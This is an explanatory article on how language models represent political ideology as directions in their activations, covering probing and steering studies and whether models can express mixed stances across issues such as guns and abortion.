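# Political ideology directions in language models and the difficulty of expressing mixed stances

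## Background: directions, steering and mixed stances

A political ideology direction is a line through a language model's internal states along which text shifts from liberal to conservative. These states are the thousands of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can estimate a passage's political slant from a few directions in these numbers, and they can push the model's answers to the left or right by adding to the numbers.

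Suppose a user asks a model to argue as someone who favours both abortion restrictions and gun control. In the United States, the first position is right-wing and the second is left-wing, so this is a mixed stance. A person could coherently hold both views because they think the state's first job is to protect life. But if a model represents all political text on a single left–right line, there may be no point on that line that matches this combination of views.

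Three claims are easy to confuse. Positions on different issues may correlate inside the model, pushing the model on one issue may change its positions on others, and the model may be unable to express a mixed position at all. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. For example, height and weight correlate among adults, but people gain weight without growing taller, and many short people are heavy.

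### Activations, directions and probes

A model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta used in several steering studies, has 32 layers, and each layer outputs 4,096 numbers per token. The numbers for one token at one layer are called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Researchers often record the activation at the last token of a text because it can include information from all the earlier tokens.

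A concept is a direction in this space if moving along a fixed arrow increases the concept and moving backwards decreases it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, formalizes this by splitting an activation h into two parts, h = r + s·d, where d is an arrow of length 1 that represents the concept, s is the position of h along d, and r is the remainder, perpendicular to d. If d points towards gun control, an essay for banning handguns should have a large positive s and an essay against background checks a negative one. One activation has a position along thousands of such directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, for which a model's activation could lie far along separate directions for tallness, symmetry and peak.

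The idea that models encode concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version is false because models arrange some features differently, such as the days of the week, which form a circle. The survey lists political perspective as a linear feature, based on one study of three models with about seven billion parameters each. The middle layers gave the clearest results in that study.

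Researchers use a linear probe to read a direction. They run labelled texts through the model, such as speeches by Democrats and Republicans, and record the activations h. They then fit a weighted sum, w·h + b, that is high for one party and low for the other. The weights w are a direction. For the user's request, researchers could fit one probe on texts about guns and another on texts about abortion, then check whether the two sets of weights point the same way.

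A probe's accuracy depends a lot on the labels. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Probes for black against white discs were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, but probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 percent. A poor result for "liberal versus conservative" could likewise mean that the researchers used the wrong distinction.

### Making a steering vector and adding it

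Researchers can change what a model writes by adding a vector to its activations. Most methods start from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Dialz, a software toolkit (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), fills a template such as "Act as if you are extremely …" with two opposing phrases and repeats this over a few hundred sentences. Each pair i gives two activations, hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻.

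Three methods turn the pairs into a vector. The most common takes the mean difference, d = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), which is the vector from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. The second takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the unit vector w that maximises Σ (w·(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻))². Its sign is arbitrary, so one has to check which end is liberal. The third fits a probe to tell the two groups apart and uses the probe's weights as the vector.

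Whatever the recipe, the intervention is an addition at a chosen layer, usually repeated for every token the model generates:

h′ = h + αd

The number α is the steering strength, and its sign determines which way it pushes. If its magnitude is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

Different recipes can give different directions. Suppose two groups of points form long, thin clouds lying side by side at a slant. The mean difference joins their centres, but the direction that best tells them apart tilts away from that line because it discounts the spread within each cloud. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between these two in three models, adjusting the strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction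 for steering was nearer the mean difference than the best direction for reading in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. However, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, used all three recipes and got nearly the same vector each time, probably because their paired prompts all differed by the same kind of inserted instruction.

Political steering of this sort affects both halves of the user's request, but it moves them in the same direction. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) includes outputs from a model steered with "Democrat" and "Republican" vectors. Given the statement that abortion should be accessible to all who need it, the unsteered model produced an answer describing the matter as complex and highly debated. With the Democrat vector added, the answer began with the heading "Abortion: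 A Fundamental Human Right". With the same vector, a prompt about restricting firearms led to an answer on handgun deaths and mass shootings. A vector that moves both topics left when α is positive will move both right when α is negative, but the user wants one to move left and the other right.

### Cosine similarity and entanglement

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, based on the angle between them. For vectors a and b, it is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), the inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for perpendicular directions, to −1 for opposite directions.

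Two directions can be drawn as arrows from the same point, one for gun control and one for abortion rights. If the arrows are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between them is 0, and pushing the activation towards gun control leaves its abortion reading unchanged. If they are 60 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.5, and each unit of push towards gun control also moves the activation half a unit towards abortion rights.

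The user's persona has to sit on the positive side of the gun arrow and the negative side of the abortion arrow. With the arrows 60 degrees apart, the points that meet both conditions fill a slice of the sheet between due south and 30 degrees below east. The slice is always exactly as wide as the angle between the arrows, so it narrows as they move closer together and disappears when they coincide.

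Two directions are entangled when their cosine is far from zero. How far depends on the number of dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value (one over the square root of 4,096), so a cosine of 0.3 between the guns and abortion directions would be very far from chance. A cosine near zero is unsurprising, since, as Lee and colleagues point out, even random concepts are almost perpendicular. Braun cites earlier work that found an unwanted entanglement, in which steering a model towards positive sentiment made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

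### Three hypotheses about mixed stances

The strong hypothesis says that a single number inside the model sets its stance on every issue, with high scores giving left-wing answers and low scores giving right-wing ones. One general probe should then predict positions on any issue as well as a specialised probe does, and steering along that probe's direction should shift the model's stance on all of them. However the user phrased the request, the model could express a mixed stance only if the issues had different cut-offs on the scale. For example, if the cut-off for supporting gun control were lower than the cut-off for supporting abortion rights, a middling score would produce support for both gun control and abortion restrictions. But no score could then produce the reverse mixture, gun rights with abortion rights, and the views would be lukewarm unless the cut-offs were far apart. A model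 that can produce both mixtures firmly and on request therefore refutes the strong hypothesis.

Under the middle hypothesis, each issue has its own direction, but the directions are entangled. Specialised probes should outperform a general one, and the cosines between them should be clearly positive. A push on guns should also shift the model's stance on abortion, and this effect should be larger for pairs of issues with higher cosines. The model can reach the mixed stance, but this takes a longer push than a consistent stance does, and longer pushes damage the text. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) gives a small example of issues that overlap but remain distinct. Abortion and LGBTQ issues shared a "social values" region of a model's activation space, and removing the LGBTQ component from it left a signal specific to abortion.

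The weak hypothesis is that the model can represent the mixed stance, and that any difficulty expressing it comes from training data or prompts. People's views correlate across issues to some degree, which political scientists call constraint, so mixed stances may be rare in the training text. If so, a clear enough description or a handful of examples should produce the persona without intervening on the activations. Failures should depend on wording and on how unusual the combination is, and the cosines should be poor predictors of which combinations fail.

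The experiment by Xu and Sun shows how the middle and weak hypotheses can each be right about a different tool. They worked with two rival ethical theories: Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built a steering vector for each theory in three open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters, by contrasting an instruction to apply the theory with a neutral instruction. A separate model then scored every answer from 0 to 1 on how far it applied each theory.

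Plain prompting separated the two scores by 0.75 to 1 point. The steering vectors moved both scores together, and the effects of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. Only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length lay along the axis that separated the theories, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.84 to 0.90 between the two vectors. Most of the rest represented a general instruction to apply some ethical framework. When Xu and Sun isolated the separating axis and steered strongly along it, they recovered 25 to 40 percent of the separation achieved by prompting before quality fell too far. By contrast, vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, moved answers in different directions.

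So the models could tell the theories apart, even though the steering vectors mostly failed to separate them. Xu and Sun note that political vectors can have the same problem. A vector built by subtracting a neutral prompt from "argue as a conservative" will contain a good deal of "take a political side". Subtracting a liberal prompt instead cancels much of that shared part. When a steered model fails to combine support for gun control with support for abortion restrictions, the cause may be how the vector was built, so a fair test also has to try prompting the model for that combination.

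### What probes miss and when steering fails

A probe can detect information that the model computes but barely uses. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation, which a probe shows, from using it, which only an intervention can show.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what affects the model's answers. They used a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, and split the model's activations into about 16,000 component features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Then they ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how strongly each affected the model's answer. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features. Removing features that were on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers, depending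 on how many they removed. Removing features that were only on the probe list flipped 6 percent, against 1 percent for random features. A single accurate left–right probe therefore does not establish the strong hypothesis, because the number it reads may have little effect on the model's stance on guns.

Steering has the opposite weakness, since it acts on the model but often not as intended. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) coined the term "anti-steerability" for cases where a vector moves an answer the wrong way. Braun then looked for the reasons in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, including one on whether abortion should be illegal and one on holding politically liberal views. Each vector came from 250 pairs of answers, and each test used 500 new questions. The vectors worked on average, but about a third of all answers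 moved in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across the question sets.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be hard to steer. The first was disagreement among the pairs: if the individual differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ point in scattered directions, averaging largely cancels them out. For the least steerable behaviours, the typical difference was more than four times as long as the resulting vector, compared with about twice as long for the most steerable. The second was overlap along the steering direction, where activations for the two opposing answers were mixed together instead of forming separate clusters. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) had already concluded in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. The evidence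 is correlational and comes from one fairly old model answering multiple-choice questions, so the exact percentages may not apply to essays or newer systems.

Later work has found related failures. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), mean-difference vectors had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts by cause. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90 percent of failures depending on the family of concepts, the prompt's activation already pointed away from the steering direction. Testing the gun vector on guns alone and the abortion vector on abortion alone would therefore help show whether a mixed stance failed because of entanglement or because one of the vectors doesn't work by itself.

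Braun also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt, some with instructions, some with worked examples, and some with the answer already filled in. All seven steered about equally well on average, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. This makes cosines between vectors for different issues harder to interpret. A low cosine between a gun vector and an abortion vector may reflect only different prompt styles, and a high one may come partly from a shared template. The comparison is most informative when researchers build both vectors in the same way and also report how well two vectors for a single issue agree.

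## One liberal–conservative direction and what it leaves out

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the best support for the strong hypothesis, that a single number inside the model sets its stance on every issue. In three models, Kim, Evans and Schein found directions that rank American politicians and news outlets from liberal to conservative and shift the slant of essays on nine issues. Whether this means a mixed stance is hard to express depends on how they found the directions, especially the score they used to label each politician.

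### Turning votes into a score

The score is DW-NOMINATE, which grew out of work by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal on voting records in Congress. Nourji (2026) explains in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that the method assumes lawmakers who usually vote together are probably close in ideology, while those who rarely agree are probably far apart.

The method starts with a table showing whether each lawmaker voted yea, voted nay or abstained on each recorded vote. It places every lawmaker at a point in a two-dimensional space and gives every vote a dividing line, with the likely yeas on one side and the likely nays on the other. It then adjusts the points and lines to match the actual votes as closely as possible. The first coordinate runs from −1 for the most liberal lawmakers to 1 for the most conservative. The second captures divisions that cut across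 the first in some periods, such as regional or racial ones. The method lets a lawmaker's position drift at a steady rate over a career, which puts different Congresses on a common scale.

Kim and colleagues used only the first coordinate, which contains no information about what any bill was for. Suppose one lawmaker votes with the Democrats on guns and with the Republicans on abortion, and another does the opposite. If the two topics come up equally often, both lawmakers score near zero, even though they disagree on both topics.

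One coordinate summarises recent congressional votes well, but party discipline may be the reason. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of X's Community Notes, cites work by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks on this problem. When parties are strongly polarised, votes follow the party split, so one dimension fits them well even if lawmakers differ on several underlying issues. A representative who privately favours both gun control and abortion restrictions may still vote with their party on both.

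### Reading the score from a model

Kim and colleagues wrote 552 prompts, one for each person who served in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". The model had not yet written anything about policy, so its activations at that point could only reflect what it associated with the name.

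The models were Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. Each has 32 layers, and each layer has 32 attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Kim and colleagues recorded the output x of every head and fitted a separate linear probe to each, which makes 1,024 probes per model. They used ridge regression, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

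Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where yᵢ is the DW-NOMINATE score of lawmaker i. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with over a hundred weights and a few hundred examples could fit accidents in the data.

They trained each probe on half of the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 1 when the two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama 2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised these figures slightly, to between 0.864 and 0.885. Many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8.

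Two checks support the claim that the relationship is linear. Small neural networks, which can fit curves as well as straight lines, did about as well as the linear probes, scoring 0.855 in Llama 2, 0.838 in Mistral and 0.872 in Vicuna. Kim and colleagues also gave the linear probes distorted targets. The best of the 1,024 heads reached only about 0.15 when the scores were shuffled among lawmakers, and the best heads reached about 0.55 when the target rose and fell several times between the liberal and conservative ends.

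Most of a 0.85 correlation could come from knowing politicians' parties rather than from ranking them accurately within each party. Suppose a probe placed every Democrat to the left of every Republican and ordered the members of each party at random. With two parties of equal size, three quarters of the variation in rank lies between the parties and the rest lies within them, so this probe would score about 0.75. If the Llama 2 probe separated the parties perfectly, it would need a correlation of only about 0.4 within each party to reach its overall 0.854, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85. If it confused a few Republicans with Democrats, the correlation within parties would have to be somewhat higher.

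Nourji's results support the same conclusion. As a control, Nourji asked models to reverse the letters of each politician's name, a task with no political content, and trained probes on the activations. The best head in Llama 2 still scored 0.771, close to what party alone would give. Evidently, the name is enough for the model to represent the politician's reputation, and asking for a political statement raises the score modestly.

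### Newspapers, foreign parties and the European Parliament

Kim and colleagues tested whether the models had simply memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, which are easy to find online. They applied the probes they had trained on lawmakers, unchanged, to prompts naming 400 popular American news outlets, and compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst score each article. The rank correlations were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. Because news outlets have no voting records, the directions must capture something broader than congressional scores.

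They also read the probes word by word while the models wrote essays. In one essay on immigration, the reading was liberal during the arguments in favour and conservative during the arguments against. So even a model with only one political number at any moment could express a mixed stance, because that number could change from one sentence to the next. For example, the reading could be liberal while the model argued for gun control and conservative in the following paragraph on abortion. A single direction would be more of a problem if the model had to hold both views at once, such as when planning the whole answer or choosing how its character would introduce itself.

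The American liberal–conservative direction predicts party positions well in only some other countries. Kim and colleagues tested the Llama 2 probes on 411 political parties outside the United States, using left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, which analyses party programmes. The correlation was 0.531 overall, 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but it was weak or negative in some other countries.

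For the European Parliament, Nourji trained new probes instead of transferring the American ones. The new probes were trained to predict left–right scores for 695 members who served between 1999 and 2004. Political scientists had estimated these scores from roll-call votes by a similar method. The table gives the best rank correlation in each model.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
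|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US names, letter-reversal task | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

The European results are much weaker, probably because the training text contains less about individual European members, especially in English. The age of the data does not explain the difference, since American Congresses from the same years gave correlations of 0.798 to 0.874.

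The heads that best predicted ideology in Congress also tended to be the ones that best predicted it in the European Parliament. Nourji ranked all the heads in each model by how well they predicted ideology in each legislature, and the two rankings correlated at 0.85, 0.92 and 0.88 in the three models, against 0.48 to 0.62 when one of the rankings came from the letter-reversal task. So models seem to handle political identity in roughly the same places for both legislatures. But each head outputs over a hundred numbers, so American and European ideology could lie along different directions within the same head. The European scores also have a second dimension, support for or opposition to European integration, which Nourji did not probe.

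### Why one number per lawmaker gives one direction

A probe trained on a single number per lawmaker finds only one direction per attention head, no matter how many political directions the model has. For example, a user might want both gun control and abortion restrictions, and a single liberal–conservative direction cannot represent those two positions separately.

Suppose a model stores a lawmaker's position on guns, g, along one arrow of length 1, and their position on abortion, a, along a second arrow perpendicular to the first. Call the arrows u and v. The two positions are completely separate in this model, and it can represent any combination of them. Now suppose the lawmaker's overall score is the average of the two, y = (g + a)/2. A probe with weights θ = (u + v)/2 predicts this score perfectly:

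θ·(gu + av) = (g + a)/2 = y

A researcher would see a perfect fit and might conclude that the model has one political dimension when it has two. Expressing the user's persona requires the difference g − a, which lies along u − v. That direction is perpendicular to θ, so the probe does not measure it.

Comparing linear with non-linear probes does not reveal the problem, because a non-linear probe still predicts one number, even if it can show that the path from liberal to conservative bends. Steering would not reveal it either. Adding αθ to the activation raises both g and a by α/2, so the stances on guns and abortion move together, just as they would if the model had only one dimension.

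Kim and colleagues showed that a shared liberal–conservative direction exists, but not that it is the only ideological direction. They suggest that future research look for more granular forms of ideology. Ruling out other directions requires labels that can differ from each other, such as a separate score for each policy area.

### Steering essays on nine issues

To steer, Kim and colleagues added the probe weights to the output of the most predictive heads at every generated token:

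x′ = x + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations, so the same α is a comparable push at every head. Positive values of α push towards conservative text. They asked the three models for short statements on nine issues: guns, abortion, immigration, climate change, gay marriage, wider LGBTQ+ rights, free speech, the regulation of social media, and whether to trust science. They tried seven values of α from −30 to 30 and six choices of how many heads to change, which produced 1,134 essays.

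OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the writer's ideology in each essay on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating from ten people, who included Democrats, Republicans and independents. When Kim and colleagues steered at least 64 attention heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Without steering, all three models leaned somewhat liberal.

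The effect had the same sign for all nine issues but varied in size. It was most reliable for immigration and abortion, ranked sixth for gun control, and was weakest for trust in science and free speech. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because people hold a wider range of views on immigration and abortion. That explanation is compatible with one direction or several, because if liberals and conservatives both praise free speech, a rater will struggle to tell them apart however the model represents the topic. Steering also affected length, especially on gun control and climate change, where essays steered left were much longer.

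At strengths beyond 30 in either direction, fewer than 40 percent of each model's essays were coherent. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion broke down into one repeated phrase. Under the middle hypothesis, a mixed stance would reach the limit of usable strengths sooner than a consistent one.

Some of the steered texts also show that slant can change while position stays the same. Kim and colleagues asked Llama 2 about the ADVANCE Act, an American law that supports nuclear power and was passed after the model's training data ended. The answers supported the law whether the model was pushed left or right, but the reasons changed. The leftward answer was that the law would cut emissions and help communities harmed by pollution, while the rightward answer was that the United States should not depend on Russia and China for energy. On same-sex marriage, a rightward push produced a poorly considered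 mixture of left and right, with a statement that people should be able to marry whomever they choose followed by one that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

### The same direction in other tasks

If the direction controlled political behaviour in general, it should affect decisions as well as essays. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested this by fitting the same kind of probe to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and steering the models on three new tasks.

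In the first, the models had to label 240 policy statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the voices of 40 lawmakers, on six topics that included abortion and military aid to Ukraine. Steering changed the labels a great deal. When Zhang steered Llama 2 far to the left by changing 32 attention heads, it called most of the statements conservative, and when Zhang steered it far to the right, it called most of the same statements liberal. Zhang compares this to a change in point of view, since the centre looks right-wing from far enough to the left.

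Qwen mostly behaved like Llama 2. Llama 3.1 mostly did the reverse and called more statements liberal when Zhang pushed it to the left, although this effect reversed when the number of heads was 32. Zhang's explanation is that Llama 3.1 represents its own ideology and the bias it detects on the same axis. More simply, the push may have made the word "liberal" a more likely answer, whatever the statement. Either way, the same method had opposite effects in different models, so pushing a model along a direction that predicts lawmakers' ideology well does not guarantee a particular behaviour.

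The second task asked a model to answer as a self-described liberal or conservative and choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Zhang used 40 wordings and limited the strength of the push to 20, because stronger pushes often produced unreadable answers. The liberal persona chose Biden almost every time in all three models, regardless of the push. The conservative persona was less stable. Pushes to the right increased its support for Trump in Llama 3.1, as expected, but increased its support for Biden in Llama 2. They had little effect in Qwen.

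Zhang takes this as a sign that models encode political ideology in several partly separate structures. The experiment cannot establish that, because the prompt already told the model which side it was on. A liberal persona that always votes for Biden cannot vote for him more often, so half of the pushes could not change the vote. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a thesis that extends the earlier study, Zhang (2026) acknowledges that naming the persona may saturate the relevant part of the activations before the steering begins. Zhang also suggests that post-training may have given the models a preference for Biden that the direction does not control. Repeating the test without a persona would help to separate these explanations.

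If the saturation explanation is right, a few words in the prompt can outweigh a push along the general direction. A user who spells out a position on each issue might then get the model to express a mixed stance, even if the direction ties the two issues together.

In the third task, Llama 2 was asked to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. When pushed to the left, it added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to a supposedly neutral sentence about transgender students. Its rewrites became more conservative and sometimes incoherent when it was pushed to the right. The direction influences vocabulary and framing here, as it did with the ADVANCE Act.

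Zhang's thesis also tested the direction on images. A probe trained on politicians' names was applied to 550 official portraits of members of Congress, and its readings correlated at 0.54 with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores. For images that members had posted on Twitter, the correlation was 0.58 after Zhang averaged each member's images. Zhang concludes that names, parties, ideology and visual style share one representational dimension. They do share a direction, but each comparison again uses a single score that, as the thesis notes, tracks party very closely, so none could have revealed a lawmaker who was liberal on guns and conservative on abortion.

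### Tweets, and what a gap between two probes can show

Lawmakers' own words are a more natural source for a political direction than their names. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to tell Republican from Democratic tweets, using 190,491 tweets posted by members of Congress between 2016 and 2023. Tam probed the full activation at each layer rather than single attention heads.

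Her measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The first few layers were barely better than guessing. By layer 14 the AUC had passed 0.92, and at layer 18 it was 0.945, and 0.935 on tweets held out from training. When Tam asked the model which party the author belonged to, it was right only 64 percent of the time.

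Tam then tried the mean difference between the two parties at layer 18, which had an AUC of only 0.715. She infers that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, since the line between the two averages does not capture it. That would be evidence against the strong hypothesis if it were right, but the same gap can also arise in another way.

Let δ be the vector between the two party averages, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary within each party. The signal-to-noise ratio of a direction w is

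s = (w·δ) / √(wᵀΣw)

which is the gap between the parties along w, divided by the spread within them. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, set out two textbook results about this ratio. If the readings within each party follow a bell curve, the AUC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. And the direction with the highest ratio is Σ⁻¹δ, which equals the mean difference only in special cases, such as when the noise is the same in every direction.

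Tam's figures imply a ratio of about 2.26 for the probe and about 0.80 for the mean difference. A model with only one party dimension can reproduce both. Suppose party affects a single number, x₁. Republicans average 0.80 more than Democrats on it, and the spread within each party is 1. A second number, x₂, has the same average for both parties and a spread of 1. It might record how formal a tweet is. Formality also affects x₁, so the noise in the two numbers is correlated, with a coefficient of 0.935.

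Party affects only x₁, so the mean difference points along x₁ alone, and its ratio of party gap to spread is 0.80. The best probe uses x₁ − 0.935x₂ instead. Subtracting 0.935x₂ leaves the party gap at 0.80 but cancels most of the noise, reducing the spread to √(1 − 0.935²), or about 0.355. The ratio rises to about 2.25, almost exactly matching Tam's probe.

A real activation has 4,096 numbers, so the correlation of 0.935 does not have to hold between two particular numbers, which would be unusual. It is enough for the other 4,095 together to predict about 87 percent of the variation in x₁ within each party. Tam measured a separation of 1.94 standard deviations along the probe, whereas the formula implies 2.26, so the bell-curve assumption is only approximate. Using 1.94 lowers the required correlation to about 0.91 and changes nothing else.

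This also happens with other concepts. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* that an unrelated feature can skew a probe trained to separate true from false statements, even when the model represents truth along a single direction. In their experiments, too, the mean difference usually worked better for steering than the probe's direction.

A more basic problem with Tam's inference is that comparing the probe with the mean difference cannot show how many dimensions there are, because both are single directions. Two party labels give only two averages, and the difference between them blends the issues into one direction, however many issues divide the parties. Tam's conclusion may well be true, but showing it would require labels for more than two groups or for separate issues.

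### When a push leaves the stance where it was

Tam's steering experiments are more informative about mixed stances. She had the model complete 150 openings on contested topics, such as "Medicare for All would". As it wrote, she pushed the activation at layer 18 to the left or right along the probe's direction, by 15 to 30 percent of the activation's length. She also tried ablation, which removes the activation's component along that direction.

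Many completions switched sides with the direction of the push. On a 15-dollar minimum wage, the leftward version cited a think tank's estimate that about 41 million workers would earn more, and the rightward version cited another think tank's estimate of what it would cost the average family. But both completions of "Repealing Obamacare would" opposed repeal, with the leftward version quoting a Democratic senator and the rightward version citing medical charities. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up on the same direction, reports that pushes sometimes produced left-leaning text where Tam expected right-leaning text, and the reverse. Tam does not count how often each pattern occurred, so it is unclear whether the Obamacare case is typical.

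Ablation did not make the model neutral either. With the partisan component removed, it generated a conservative argument, that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and a liberal one, that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Plenty of moderate Democrats would agree with both statements. Neither answer came from the model's position along Tam's direction, because the ablation had set that position to zero at layer 18.

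She offers three explanations for the remaining lean. The language model may have a general bias spread through its weights, partisanship may occupy more than one dimension, or later layers may rebuild the signal after she removes it. The two-number model above suggests a fourth. In that model, the best probe is tilted about 43 degrees away from the line between the party averages, so deleting the probe's direction leaves roughly two thirds of the gap between the parties. Some lean would therefore remain even if partisanship had only one dimension and no later layer rebuilt the signal. Ablating the mean difference as well would help test this explanation.

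Tam also broke the direction down into narrower components with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Tiwari and colleagues used on truth probes. Of the ten components that carried the most party information, five had a recognisable political theme. One responded to Republican attacks on the Biden administration, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. According to *The Neutral Mask*, a third responded to Democratic advocacy on both abortion and guns. If that component drives the model's answers, strengthening it to support gun control would also strengthen support for abortion rights, which is the opposite of what the user wants. The evidence for this shared theme is thin, because Tam identified it by reading the 30 tweets that activated the component most, and the component also responded weakly to prompts about breakfast and buying a car.

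Other components had more to do with style than with policy. In the follow-up, Tam gave 84 openings to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and almost all of them fell on the Republican side of the direction even though the answers were balanced. Part of the reason was a component that responded to numbered lists, citations and formal language. Republicans had written most of the tweets that activated it strongly, so the probe scored formal formatting as mildly Republican. A change in formatting can therefore shift the reading on the direction without any change in the model's position.

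The follow-up also compared the Instruct model with its base version, which Meta had trained only to continue text. Steering the base model along the voting-rights component made its answers on abortion and diversity programmes more progressive, but the same steering left the Instruct model's answers balanced. A chat model can therefore contain a narrow political component and still not respond to it at the strengths Tam tried. Without steering, the base model continued the opening about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege" and the one about Medicare for All with "a disaster for the American people". The first position is left-wing and the second right-wing, but they appeared in separate texts and the model was not asked to combine them.

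## Separate directions for economic, foreign, civil and social questions

In surveys, people's social views do not reliably predict their economic views, which is a good reason to label each policy area separately instead of giving each lawmaker a single score. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) compared social liberalism with economic left–right position in 83 countries. The median correlation within a country was −0.015, and 46 percent of the correlations were positive.

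In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the single left–right axis with four (economic, foreign, civil and social) and looked for a separate vector for each. If a model represents the four separately, that is evidence against the strong hypothesis that one number sets its stance on everything.

### Four axes and 17 topics

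The axes come from 8values, an online political quiz.

| Axis | Left end | Right end | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Economy and jobs, taxes, banking and finance |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | World, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Civil rights, voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Technology, religion and faith, education, culture, LGBTQ |

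Hu and colleagues collected 970 headlines on these topics from AllSides, a website that rates the political bias of news outlets. They asked GPT-4o to comment on each headline as a left-leaning assistant and as a right-leaning one, each time supporting a particular idea such as wealth redistribution or deregulation. This produced about 10,000 statements. On a headline about stocks rising while the public stayed gloomy, the left-wing statement called for stronger government intervention and the right-wing one for a flat tax.

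Guns and abortion are both on the civil axis, which is awkward for the user who wants gun control and abortion restrictions. The American left favors liberty on abortion but usually wants more regulation of guns, and Hu and colleagues list regulation under authority. A left-leaning assistant told to support personal autonomy could therefore argue either way about guns. The user's persona is mixed on a left–right scale but fairly consistent on a liberty–authority scale, since it wants the state to restrict both things. Whichever way GPT-4o wrote the gun statements, the user can't adjust guns and abortion separately with a single civil vector.

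Hu and colleagues used eight open models with one to eight billion parameters: three from the Llama 3 family, two Gemma, two Qwen3 and Mistral-7B. They recorded the activation at the last token of each statement at every layer, then made vectors in the three standard ways, from the mean difference, the first principal component and the weights of a linear probe.

### Where "market" overlaps with "liberty"

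Hu and colleagues show, in a two-dimensional plot of Llama 3 8B's layer 20 activations, that right-wing statements about markets overlap with left-wing statements about liberty. They call this a confound because a single left–right probe would be fitted to similar activations with opposite labels.

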